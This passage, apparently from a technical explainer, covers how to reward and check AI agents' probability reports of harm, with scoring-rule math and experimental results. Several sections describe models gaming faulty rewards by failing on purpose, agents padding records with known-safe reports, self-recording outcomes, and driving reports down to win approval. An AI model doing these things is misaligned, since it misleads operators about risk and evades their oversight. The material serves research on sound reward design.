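|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus Brier only | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness minus log score | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Any of these, failing on purpose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

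*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that correctness minus the Brier score rewards a model most for giving its best answer and reporting its confidence honestly. The same holds for any proper score with bounded penalties, if the reward for correctness is large enough. With the log score, no fixed reward for correctness completely removes the incentive to give a worse answer.

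Tan and colleagues extend the result to rewards where the value of a right answer depends on the stated confidence. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. An honest model expects $V(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$, and the slope of this is

$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p) + \bigl[p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p)\bigr].$$

If the reward is proper, the part in brackets is zero, so a higher chance of being right raises the expected reward whenever $f(p)$ is above $g(p)$. Under a proper reward, $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence grows, so the gap $f(p)-g(p)$ is smallest at zero confidence. Besides properness, the designer therefore only needs to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero. If the reward is correctness minus $k$ times the Brier score, a right answer at zero confidence earns $1-k$ and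 a wrong one earns 0, so $k$ must not exceed 1.

The same check applies to an agent that could cause the harm it predicts. If a migration agent's risk reports carry a Brier penalty, data loss must carry a separate penalty of at least 1. Otherwise, an agent that can't make a migration safe may do better by causing data loss and reporting a risk of 100%.

### When trained models find the loophole

Rewarding a model only for its Brier score can teach it to give wrong answers. Damani and colleagues took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had already trained to answer questions correctly, and continued training it with only the Brier score as a reward. Its accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its Brier score and expected calibration error were also zero, the best possible result on both measures.

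They also built a small guessing game to test the log score. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then could either predict the next draw or answer −1 with a confidence of 0. When the reward was correctness minus the Brier score, the model guessed right 34% of the time. When the reward was correctness minus the log score, it learned to answer −1 nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero.

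Tan and colleagues found the same behaviour on ordinary questions. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on several datasets. One contains questions about a set of paragraphs, two of which they removed at random, making a question harder when a removed paragraph contained part of the answer. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Reward | Paragraphs, easy | Paragraphs, medium | Paragraphs, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
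|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness minus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Minus Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the paragraph questions, doubling the Brier weight cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, compared with training for correctness alone. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since a model should give up only where it expects to fail. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues warn that if overall accuracy rises during training, a developer could miss that the model is abandoning its hardest questions.

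The incentive alone doesn't determine the result. On BigMath, the doubled weight made almost no difference, even on hard problems that the model got right only a third of the time. On DeepMath, another set of mathematics problems, accuracy collapsed at every level of difficulty. Damani and colleagues also trained a model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, using correctness minus the log score as the reward. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with the Brier score. Tan and colleagues don't establish what determines whether a model finds the loophole, so a successful run on one dataset doesn't show that a faulty reward is safe on another.

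A designer who wants to use the log score can reduce its weight. Tan and colleagues also tried a weight of about 0.19, and accuracy stayed close to the level reached by training only for correctness. At this weight, a model gains by failing on purpose only when its chance of success is below about 1.3%. Clipping the stated confidence at about 0.5% and 99.5% removes the remaining incentive.

Another approach is to apply the calibration reward only to the part of the response that discusses and states the confidence, not to the answer. Damani and colleagues credit this approach to *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel and colleagues, 2025), which trains models with a clipped log score and no reward for correctness. When Damani and colleagues tried the approach with the Brier score, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and the expected calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08.

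### How much a sound reward improves calibration

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues compared two rewards: correctness alone, and correctness minus the Brier score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model trained with the Brier term gave its answer, analyzed what might be wrong with it, and then stated a confidence. They tested the models on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics and science.

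| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. On other datasets it reduced the error to 0.21, which is less than half the error from training for correctness alone but still large. A model with that error could be right 60% of the time with a stated confidence of 81%. Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern, with errors of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere.

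The correctness-only model was not trained to state a confidence, and nearly all its confidences were above 90%. Its disadvantage might have come partly from not analyzing its uncertainty. To check this, Damani and colleagues asked it to write the same kind of uncertainty analysis as the model trained with the Brier term, but its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, so the reward explains most of the improvement.

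The size of the improvement varies between models. The Brier term lowered the error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B. On one dataset of common-sense questions, the model rewarded only for correctness looked well calibrated by chance, because every method got about 90% of the answers right and that model's usual reported confidence was 85% to 100%.

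A model's confidences should also be consistent with one another. If only one answer can be right, the confidences a model gives to different answers in separate attempts shouldn't add up to more than 1. On HotpotQA, the sums for the model trained with the Brier term clustered around 1. On less familiar questions they were often higher, so the model was sometimes confident in answers that contradicted each other.

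Wu and colleagues, who got the same formula by averaging rewards over all thresholds, also found that the benefit shrank on unfamiliar tasks. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, their model's smoothed calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after training for correctness alone. When they tested the mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, its error was 0.46, down from 0.82 before training. It had also become better at giving higher confidences to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Wu and colleagues describe this as a transferable skill, but the model got only 6% of the answers right, so an error of 0.46 means that it still greatly overstated its chances.

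The critic, a network that predicts the reward during training, provided a second estimate of success. Its error was lower than that of stated confidence on BeyondAIME, at 0.06, but much higher on SimpleQA, at 0.67. A designer who uses a critic to report risk should test it on tasks unlike those in its training.

When an agent reports a risk at every step, the final outcome doesn't show which step went wrong. Wu and colleagues had a model state its confidence in each step of a solution, combined these numbers into one, and scored only the combined number. One version multiplied them. Ten steps at 80% then give an overall confidence of 11%, so the model can score well on a solution that is probably wrong while expressing high confidence in every step. Another version used the lowest number, so the model could report low overall confidence only by giving at least one step a low confidence.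 This version had a smaller calibration error for individual steps, 0.26 compared with 0.31.

Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance improves its calibration less than scoring its confidence does. Damani and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for saying that it didn't know and 0 for a wrong answer. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than when it was rewarded for correctness alone. This fits the theory of threshold penalties, since the reward depends only on whether the model's confidence is above 50%. The researchers had to tell the model not to abstain during the test so that they could measure its confidence.

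The training algorithm also matters. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) includes a step that divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Damani and colleagues left out that step, as did Tan and colleagues, so their results don't show how well the Brier score works with it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) is subtitled "GRPO Induces Overconfidence for Stochastic Outcomes". Overconfidence is what we would expect from the earlier two-response example, in which the division favoured understating the risk.

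### Sound rewards that lean one way

Two rewards can both make honest reporting the best strategy and still lead to different mistakes. A model never learns its best report exactly, and a proper reward can penalize errors in one direction less than errors in the other.

Tan and colleagues ordered a series of proper rewards by whether they emphasize small or large risks. At one end is a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, which gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Its weight at each risk threshold $r$ is $1/r$, so it emphasizes small risks. The series also includes a family called Overconfidence-$k$, which puts more weight on large risks. The table shows the expected loss for a model that believes its risk of error is 50% but reports 30% or 70%.

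| Reward | Cost of reporting 30% | Cost of reporting 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 |

In the experiments, models trained with rewards closer to the hybrid end of the series generally understated their risk of error less. The exception was Qwen 3 (4B) on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers lowered its accuracy. Models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident, as expected when the reward ignores confidence.

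An operator who worries more about understated risks than about false alarms could therefore use the hybrid. Honest reports still earn the highest expected reward under it, which is not true when the penalty is multiplied after harm. But the hybrid may weaken the incentive to attempt hard tasks. An honest attempt with a 40% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.09 under the hybrid, 0.16 under correctness minus the Brier score and 0.40 under correctness alone. On the hard DeepMath problems, accuracy was 29% with the hybrid and 40% with correctness minus the Brier score. The weaker incentive may be one reason for the lower accuracy, although the hybrid passes Tan and colleagues' test of whether a reward encourages failing on purpose.

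### Formulas stated in a prompt

A designer can also describe the scoring formula in the prompt and hope that the model responds to it without further training. There is little evidence on whether models do this. Mopgar's trading agents became more cautious after reading a list of numerical penalties, but they did not state probabilities.

Wu and colleagues' experiment with random thresholds comes closer, because the prompts stated the points the model would earn in training. The threshold hardly affected how often the model refused to answer. Even at a threshold of 1, where the stated penalty for a mistake is unlimited, the model gave some wrong answers.

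This is weak evidence about stated probabilities because the model only had to answer or refuse. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to noisy training with constantly changing thresholds, so it may also be weak evidence of how an untrained model would respond to a formula. In the urn experiment, people who saw the details of a sound formula became less honest. A model that learned from human writing might do the same, or it might calculate the best report.

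Urns would also make a good test for models, since the experimenter knows the honest answer. The prompt could state that the chance of drawing the red urn is 10% and ask the model to report that chance under one of three penalties. A model that minimizes its expected penalty should report 10% under the Brier score, 0 under absolute error and 100% under the signed error $y-r$. A control prompt with no formula would show whether the model can repeat the probability. If the model reported 10% every time, putting a formula in the prompt would have little effect, whether the formula was sound or faulty.

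## Measuring whether risk reports match outcomes

An agent with every reason to be honest can still report the wrong risks, because it may know little about them or may not have finished learning. The operator can check how accurate its reports are by comparing them with what happened.

### Keeping and scoring a log

The operator should first define the harm and set a deadline for observing it. For migrations, harm might mean that a script finds a record missing from the new database within 30 days. Without a fixed definition, whoever fills in the log can decide afterward that a few lost records don't count. The outcome is pending until the 30 days have passed, and counting it as harmless before then would make the harm rate look too low.

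The system should store every report before the action runs, so that nobody can revise it later. It should also keep reports on blocked actions, though most of those actions will never have an outcome.

Suppose an agent's log covers 40 migrations, and the agent used only three values for its reports.

| Report | Migrations | Data losses | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
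| 20% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% |

A *reliability plot* puts the report on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. Here the points for 5% and 20% lie above the diagonal, which suggests that the agent understates small risks. The point for 60% lies below it. But the evidence is weak, because even if the true risk were 5%, twenty migrations would produce two or more losses 26% of the time. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* therefore recommends adding a band to the plot that shows how far a calibrated agent's points would fall from the diagonal by chance.

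The average Brier score for the log is 0.166. To see where it comes from, let $n_k$ be the number of actions with report $r_k$, $f_k$ the frequency of harm among them, $\bar f$ the frequency in the whole log (the *base rate*) and $N$ the number of actions. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(r_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

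The calibration term measures the distance of the points from the diagonal. Resolution measures how well the reports separate dangerous actions from safe ones, and it lowers the penalty. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, which is 25% here. For this log,

$$0.00625 - 0.0275 + 0.1875 = 0.16625.$$

The split is exact only if all the reports in a group are equal.

An agent that always reported the base rate of 25% would score 0.1875, so this agent's reports improve on that score by 0.021. The standard error of that difference is about 0.031, so the improvement could easily be luck. If the improvement stayed the same size, the operator would need about 340 migrations for it to reach twice its standard error. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the agent, because nobody knew the base rate in advance. An operator with older records can use the rate from those instead.

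### Why calibration error must not be the reward

The log's expected calibration error is 0.075. Always reporting 25% would reduce the error to zero, as with the constant rain forecasts in Brier's example, but would not help anyone decide which migrations to check. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of models that grade reasoning steps, calls this "predictor collapse".

 

The base rate also does well on other calibration measures. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, on all the measures known before theirs, replacing every report with the average report never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. The average report in the log is 22.5%, and giving that number every time would cut the ECE from 0.075 to 0.025.

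An agent can also make its record look calibrated by misreporting later risks. Suppose it has reported 10% for 100 migrations and 15 of them lost data. If it then reports 10% for 50 migrations that it knows to be safe, harm will have followed exactly 10% of the 150 reports. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a strategy of this kind. It also proves that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can make honesty exactly optimal in every case. Some measures can make honesty approximately optimal, and one of the paper's measures does this by adding a small amount of squared error.

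If all the reports come before any of the outcomes, honest reports have the lowest expected error on a measure by Hartline and colleagues. It splits the reports into two bins at a random boundary, totals the differences between reports and outcomes in each bin, squares the two totals and averages over all boundaries. The measure is still a weak reward, because over 1,000 randomly drawn actions, honest reports beat always reporting the base rate by only a thousandth of their margin under the Brier score. Multiplying the measure by 1,000 would magnify its noise as well.

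Choosing between systems by ECE can go wrong in the same way. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared two confidence signals from small language models on 842 questions. Stated confidence, after adjustment, had a lower ECE than agreement among repeated answers, 0.033 against 0.068, but it mostly stayed near the base rate. Agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.

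### The choice of bins

ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the reports. The log's ECE is 0.075 with two bins of equal width, split at 50%, but 0.025 with two bins of 20 migrations each. In the second grouping, the second bin mixes the 20% reports, which were too low, with the 60% reports, which were too high, so the errors cancel.

Published ECE figures also change with the number of bins. For the same set of confidences, *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.133 with five equal-width bins and 0.156 with twenty. ECE is more sensitive to binning when reports cluster on a few values, because a small shift in a bin boundary can move a whole cluster into another bin. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) gives this as the reason GPT-5.2's ECE on a general-knowledge test differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins.

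More bins show finer detail but leave fewer cases in each, so chance alone produces gaps between reported risks and outcome rates. A perfectly calibrated agent that made the log's 40 reports would have an average ECE of 0.072, so the log's ECE of 0.075 is not evidence of miscalibration. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the best number of bins grows with the sample size.

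*Isotonic regression* chooses the bins from the data. It takes the observed frequency for each report value, from the lowest report to the highest, and merges neighbours wherever the frequency falls as the report rises. The log needs no merging. But if none of the ten migrations with a 20% report had lost data, the method would merge them with the twenty at 5%, two of which did, and give all thirty a frequency of 2 in 30, or 6.7%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* recommends isotonic regression after finding that 9, 10 and 11 equal bins gave drastically different plots of the same 86 rain forecasts.

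### Rare harms

Suppose an agent reports 1% for every action and the operator wants to know whether the real rate is 2%. By the usual standard, a test should wrongly reject a correct 1% in 5% of cases, half of them in each direction, and should detect a real 2% in 80% of cases. After $n$ actions, the observed rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The alarm level must therefore be 1.96 standard errors above 1% and 0.84 standard errors below 2%:

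$$0.01 + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.01\times0.99}{n}} = 0.02 - 0.84\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times0.98}{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$\sqrt n = \frac{1.96\times0.0995 + 0.84\times0.14}{0.01} \approx 31.3,$$

so the operator needs about 980 actions. In a thousand actions, a 1% rate produces 10 harms on average and a 2% rate produces 20. An alarm at 17 harms would go off about 3% of the time at the lower rate and 78% of the time at the higher one.

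Rarer harm requires proportionally more actions to measure. Telling a 0.1% rate of harm from a 0.2% rate takes about 10,000 actions. Comparing two agents takes more actions than comparing one agent with a fixed rate, about 2,300 per agent if their rates are 1% and 2%. A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, since an agent with a 1% risk of harm per action has a 5% chance of completing 300 actions without harm.

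Operators can try to get more data in three ways, and each depends on an assumption.

Pooling reports from different tasks or agents can hide errors that cancel out. If an agent reports a 1% risk for 500 file copies that never fail and for 500 migrations that fail 2% of the time, the pooled log looks perfectly calibrated. Pooling also overstates the evidence when harms share a cause. If migrations run in batches of five that all succeed or all fail together, a thousand migrations provide only as much information as 200 independent ones.

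Near misses, such as losses that a backup check catches in time, are more common than harms. If there were ten for every real loss, the operator would be comparing rates of 10% and 20% and would need only about 85 actions. This assumes the ratio stays at ten to one, but a better backup check would turn losses into near misses, so the near-miss count would rise while the system became safer.

Simulated harms are easy to produce and repeat, but the simulation has to fail in the same ways as the real system, and the agent has to behave the same way in both. Designers also tend to plant faults far more often than they occur in real use. If 1% of real migrations are faulty and half of the test ones are, the odds of a fault are 99 times higher in the test. An agent that is calibrated for real work and doesn't know that faults are more common in the test will appear to understate risk badly. The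 operator can correct for this by multiplying the odds in each report by 99 before comparing it with the test outcome, which turns a reported risk of 0.1% into about 9%. This correction works only if planted faults look like natural ones.

### Harms missing from the record

Even organisations that look for harm miss much of it. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), checked whether hospitals had recorded harm to Medicare patients that an earlier HHS OIG review had identified. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of the 266 events were absent from the hospitals' systems, and it was unclear whether another 16% had been recorded. For 46% of the missed events, staff had not considered the event to be harm, which is a good reason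 to write down a definition of harm first.

A proper score rewards an agent for reporting the probability that the system will record harm, so these gaps lower the report that scores best. If the system records a fraction $c$ of harms and never records a harm that didn't happen, an agent with belief $p$ gets its best expected score by reporting $cp$. The hospital figures put $c$ between 35% and 51%, so an agent that believed the risk was 10% would score best by reporting between 3.5% and 5.1%. The reliability plot would still show perfect calibration, because it uses the same incomplete record.

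If the operator knows $c$, dividing the report by it recovers the agent's belief. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, discuss the harder case in which detection varies. If staff notice 90% of losses from customer tables and 10% of losses from old logs, an agent that believes both risks are 10% does best by reporting 9% and 1%, and no single factor corrects both. Without further assumptions, the operator can't tell from the record whether a case with no recorded harm was safe or the harm went unnoticed.

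The designer can also correct the score for errors in the record. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) gives a formula for doing this when the rates of missed harms and false alarms are known. If the record misses half of all harms and contains no false alarms, the corrected Brier penalty is $r^2$ when the record shows no harm and $2(1-r)^2 - r^2$ when it shows harm. On average, this penalty equals the ordinary Brier penalty with a perfect record, so an honest report again minimizes the expected penalty. The corrected penalties vary more, and the designer has to estimate the error rates, for example by thoroughly checking a random sample of actions that the record lists as harmless.

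False alarms matter most when harm is rare. If the record misses half of all harms and wrongly reports harm after 1% of safe actions, the best report for a 0.1% risk is about 1.05%, roughly ten times the true risk.

No correction helps if the agent records the outcome itself. It can report zero risk, record no harm and never receive a penalty. It doesn't have to intend this, because training on its own judgments will reinforce lenient ones. A check that the agent can't edit should record the outcome instead.

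### Lessons drawn from luck

An accurate record can still mislead an agent that reads too much into one entry. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) describes an October 2026 test of this with 11 language models. Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools and a log of at least 180 past runs per tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and the experimenter assigned a success or a temporary failure. A model then wrote a lesson from the run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. A fresh session of the same model saw the full log, the last result and one note, and chose a tool for the next run.

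The models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when the note was a lesson from a chance failure of the better tool, and in 0.4% when the note was irrelevant or a lesson from a success. One failure should have made almost no difference. In a sample task, the better tool had failed in 38 of 240 runs, so one more failure would raise its failure rate from 15.8% to 16.2%, far below the other tool's 39.6%.

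The effect varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading such a lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was also much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent (4 percentage points instead of 18). Without that statement, a failure could reasonably be taken as evidence that the tool had just broken, so not every switch was a clear mistake. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect.

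Nakayashiki suggests, but didn't test, that the instructions partly cause the problem, because after a failure they ask the writer to explain what went wrong. Telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and allowing the writer to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change worked for every model, and the study didn't test whether they would also stop a model from learning that a tool really had broken.

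The models chose tools and did not state probabilities, so the size of the effect on risk reports is unknown. But designs like *CaliMem*, in which the agent rewrites its notes after each result, have the same weakness. It is sensible to give the agent the running count of harms along with any lesson, but some of these models had the counts and still followed the lesson.

### Recalibrating after the fact

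If reports are wrong in a consistent way, the operator can correct them without retraining the agent. *Platt scaling* fits a straight line to the log odds. The corrected probability $q$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\ln\frac{r}{1-r},$$

and a program chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise the log score on past outcomes. This can exactly undo several of the faulty formulas, if the agent has fully learned its best report. Squared error with misses weighted three times multiplies the odds by 3, which $a = -\ln 3$ and $b = 1$ reverse. The cubic penalty halves the log odds, so $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ restore them. *Temperature scaling* is the version with $a$ fixed at zero.

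Isotonic regression can correct any pattern in which higher reports go with higher risk, by replacing each report with the observed frequency in its bin. In the migration log, 5% becomes 10%, 20% becomes 30% and 60% becomes 50%. The Brier score falls to 0.160 and the calibration term falls to zero, but the calibration term is always zero on the data used for the fit. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) accepts such a fit for diagnosing past forecasts but requires independent data to evaluate a correction meant for future ones.

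Isotonic regression, the more flexible method, also needs more data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* tried both methods on about 1,000 items, testing each correction on items left out of its fit. Temperature scaling lowered the calibration error from 0.143 to 0.073, and isotonic regression only to 0.108. Temperature scaling did better under all five binning rules. Neither method can separate risks that were reported as the same number, such as the risks below 50% that are all reported as zero under absolute error.

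A correction is based on how the agent behaved while the operator was collecting the data. If the agent reported half the true risk then, but further training makes it honest, a correction that doubles its reports will turn an honest 10% into 20%.

Correction fails more thoroughly when the agent gains from a low corrected number. Suppose the controller approves actions with a corrected risk of at most 5%, and the agent wants approval for actions that it believes have a 10% risk. It reports 5% for them, but harm follows 10% of them, so the operator starts doubling its reports. The agent learns to report 2.5%. The operator then refits the correction and multiplies by four, and the agent moves to 1.25%. Each refit halves the report. If the agent can state only whole percentages, it soon reports zero for both these actions and safe ones, and no later correction can separate them.

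## How well language models' risk predictions match outcomes

The tools for checking a log of risk reports work on any stated probability, but a language model can state probabilities about very different events. A migration agent might give any of these:

- *confidence in a judgment*, the probability that something it has just stated is true, for example that the script copied every table
- *a forecast of its own success*, the probability that it will finish the task as the user asked
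- *a prediction of harm*, the probability that an action will damage something, such as the customer records
- *a forecast of an outside event*, which the agent doesn't control, such as an outage at the company that hosts the database

A migration can have a high risk of failure but a low risk of harm. If half of all migration scripts stop with an error before they change anything, the agent should expect to fail at least half the time, but the risk of data loss may be 1%. A migration can also pass every test and still lose records that no test covers. An agent can therefore forecast failure accurately and be badly wrong about harm, or the reverse. As before, an agent that is overconfident about success understates its risk of failure.

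### Confidence in a single judgment

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models as household robots in a simulator. It gave each model the same 100 tasks, which ranged from simple gestures to finding a mop, cleaning a stain and then sitting down. The models were GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro.

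After every action, the model classified the action as having made progress, changed nothing or undone something, and gave the probability that this classification was right. In about half the runs, the simulator introduced a fault, for example by making the robot drop an object. It gave no error message, so the model had to detect the fault from the next image and a list of visible objects.

The ECE of these judgments ranged from 0.056 for GPT-6.1 Terra to 0.303 for DeepSeek, and the models were overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others. All eight models were right less often when they reported progress than when they reported no change, but they did not lower their confidence to match. Several models, notably MiMo and the two Claude models, were underconfident when they reported no change. In one run, DeepSeek picked up a mop and correctly reported progress. The simulator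 then made it drop the mop, and DeepSeek wrongly reported no change. It gave 99% confidence both times.

The models also listed which parts of the task they had completed. Late in a run, they overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. Seven of the eight became less confident as the run went on, but their accuracy fell more than their confidence did. Gemini's average confidence stayed between 96% and 97% throughout.

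Many of the false reports of progress came from misreading the task. Luna acted on the wrong object in 71% of its false reports, and DeepSeek did so in 67%. In 54% of its false reports, Terra acted on the right object but didn't meet the task's conditions. These shares are approximate because GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the tested models, sorted the reports.

Yang and colleagues then recalibrated the confidences with a version of Platt scaling, testing each correction on tasks left out of its fit. ECE fell for every model. The lowest ECE, 0.0003, was for Gemini's judgments about single actions, because the correction put all of Gemini's confidences into a single bin whose average matched its accuracy. Gemini's original confidences had hardly distinguished right judgments from wrong ones. When a right judgment was compared with a wrong one, the right one had the higher confidence 53% of the time,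 compared with 83% for Terra and 50% for guessing.

A model's ECE also depends on how hard the test is. A model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.05 on questions it gets right 90% of the time and 0.85 on questions it gets right 10% of the time. ECEs from tests of different difficulty therefore can't show which model judges its own accuracy better.

### Forecasts of an agent's own success

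In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues collected forecasts at several points during 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires changes to several files at once. One agent worked on the task and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run tests. It saw the work so far during the task and the finished patch afterwards.

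The table converts the average estimates into risks of failure.

| Model | Tasks failed | Stated risk at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 65% | 33% | 37% | 53% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 13% | 20% | 33% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 42% | 63% | 83% | 39% |

Before work began, Gemini's average forecast was a 1% risk of failure. The only overstated risk in the table is Claude's, three quarters of the way through. The averages for GPT and Gemini were also closest to the actual failure rate at that point. Stated risk rose during 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, but it rose by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, so the closer averages don't show that the models had learned which attempts were going badly.

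These errors would matter to an operator who accepts patches without review when the reported risk is 30% or less. When the second agent was simply asked to review the patch, 72% of its estimates for failed patches fell within that limit. Asking it to look for bugs first reduced that share to 45%.

The bug-hunting prompt also lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But it raised GPT's stated risk by about the same amount for good patches (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points), which brought the average closer to the actual failure rate without better separating good patches from bad. Stated risk rose more for bad patches than for good ones with Claude (16 points against 8) and Gemini (18 against 5), which suggests that these models found some real faults. With only 100 tasks, both differences could be due to chance.

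Showing the models the finished patch did not clearly improve their predictions either. All three separated successes from failures slightly better before the work began than afterward, although these differences could also be due to chance. In one case, an agent estimated a 55% risk of failure because it lacked the exact name of a browser setting. After it was shown a plausible patch, it estimated 18%, but the patch failed.

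The newer models in the household simulator also understated their risk of failure. Their success rates ranged from 33% to 59%. Each model listed the requirements it expected to meet and gave the probability that the list was exactly right. Most lists included every requirement, so the probability was usually a forecast of complete success, but a list that correctly predicted a failure also counted as right.

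Before starting, the models generally expected to meet nearly all the requirements. They lowered their expectations as they worked, and all eight models' judgments after the task were more accurate than their forecasts before it. But their confidence also rose, and their expected calibration error (ECE) after the task was still between 0.092 and 0.354. Mistakes about single actions affected the forecasts. When a model falsely reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, its predicted completion rose by 31 points on average, while its forecast accuracy fell by 27 points.

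After finishing a task, a household model was more confident in a right judgment than in a wrong one 69% to 86% of the time. For the reviewers of finished patches, the range was 51% to 58%. The household models are newer and may be better at judging themselves, but they also had an easier job. Some household tasks were trivial and others had many parts, which makes failures easier to predict, and the models had the full history of their own actions.

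*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can also be calibrated at every step and still misjudge the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and correctly states a 10% risk of error for each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 65%. If they all come from a single misunderstanding, so that either every step is wrong or none is, the chance is 10%. Hathidara avoids this problem by having the agent predict whether the task will eventually succeed. This also removes the need to label each step right or wrong, which is hard when several actions could lead to success.

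Lin and colleagues measured the calibration of four models in runs of up to 50 steps. They found that pooling early and late forecasts could hide overconfidence that appeared only late, just as pooling different tasks can. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, so asking an agent about its chances may add little to knowing how many steps it has taken.

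### The chance that an action causes harm

Predictions of harm are harder to check, because someone must first decide what counts as harm. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) counts a response as harmful if a judging program labels it unsafe. The researchers gave prompts from three safety datasets to Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, and stopped each response after its first few tokens (words or parts of words). They had the model complete each partial response 16 times and used the share of unsafe completions as the actual risk.

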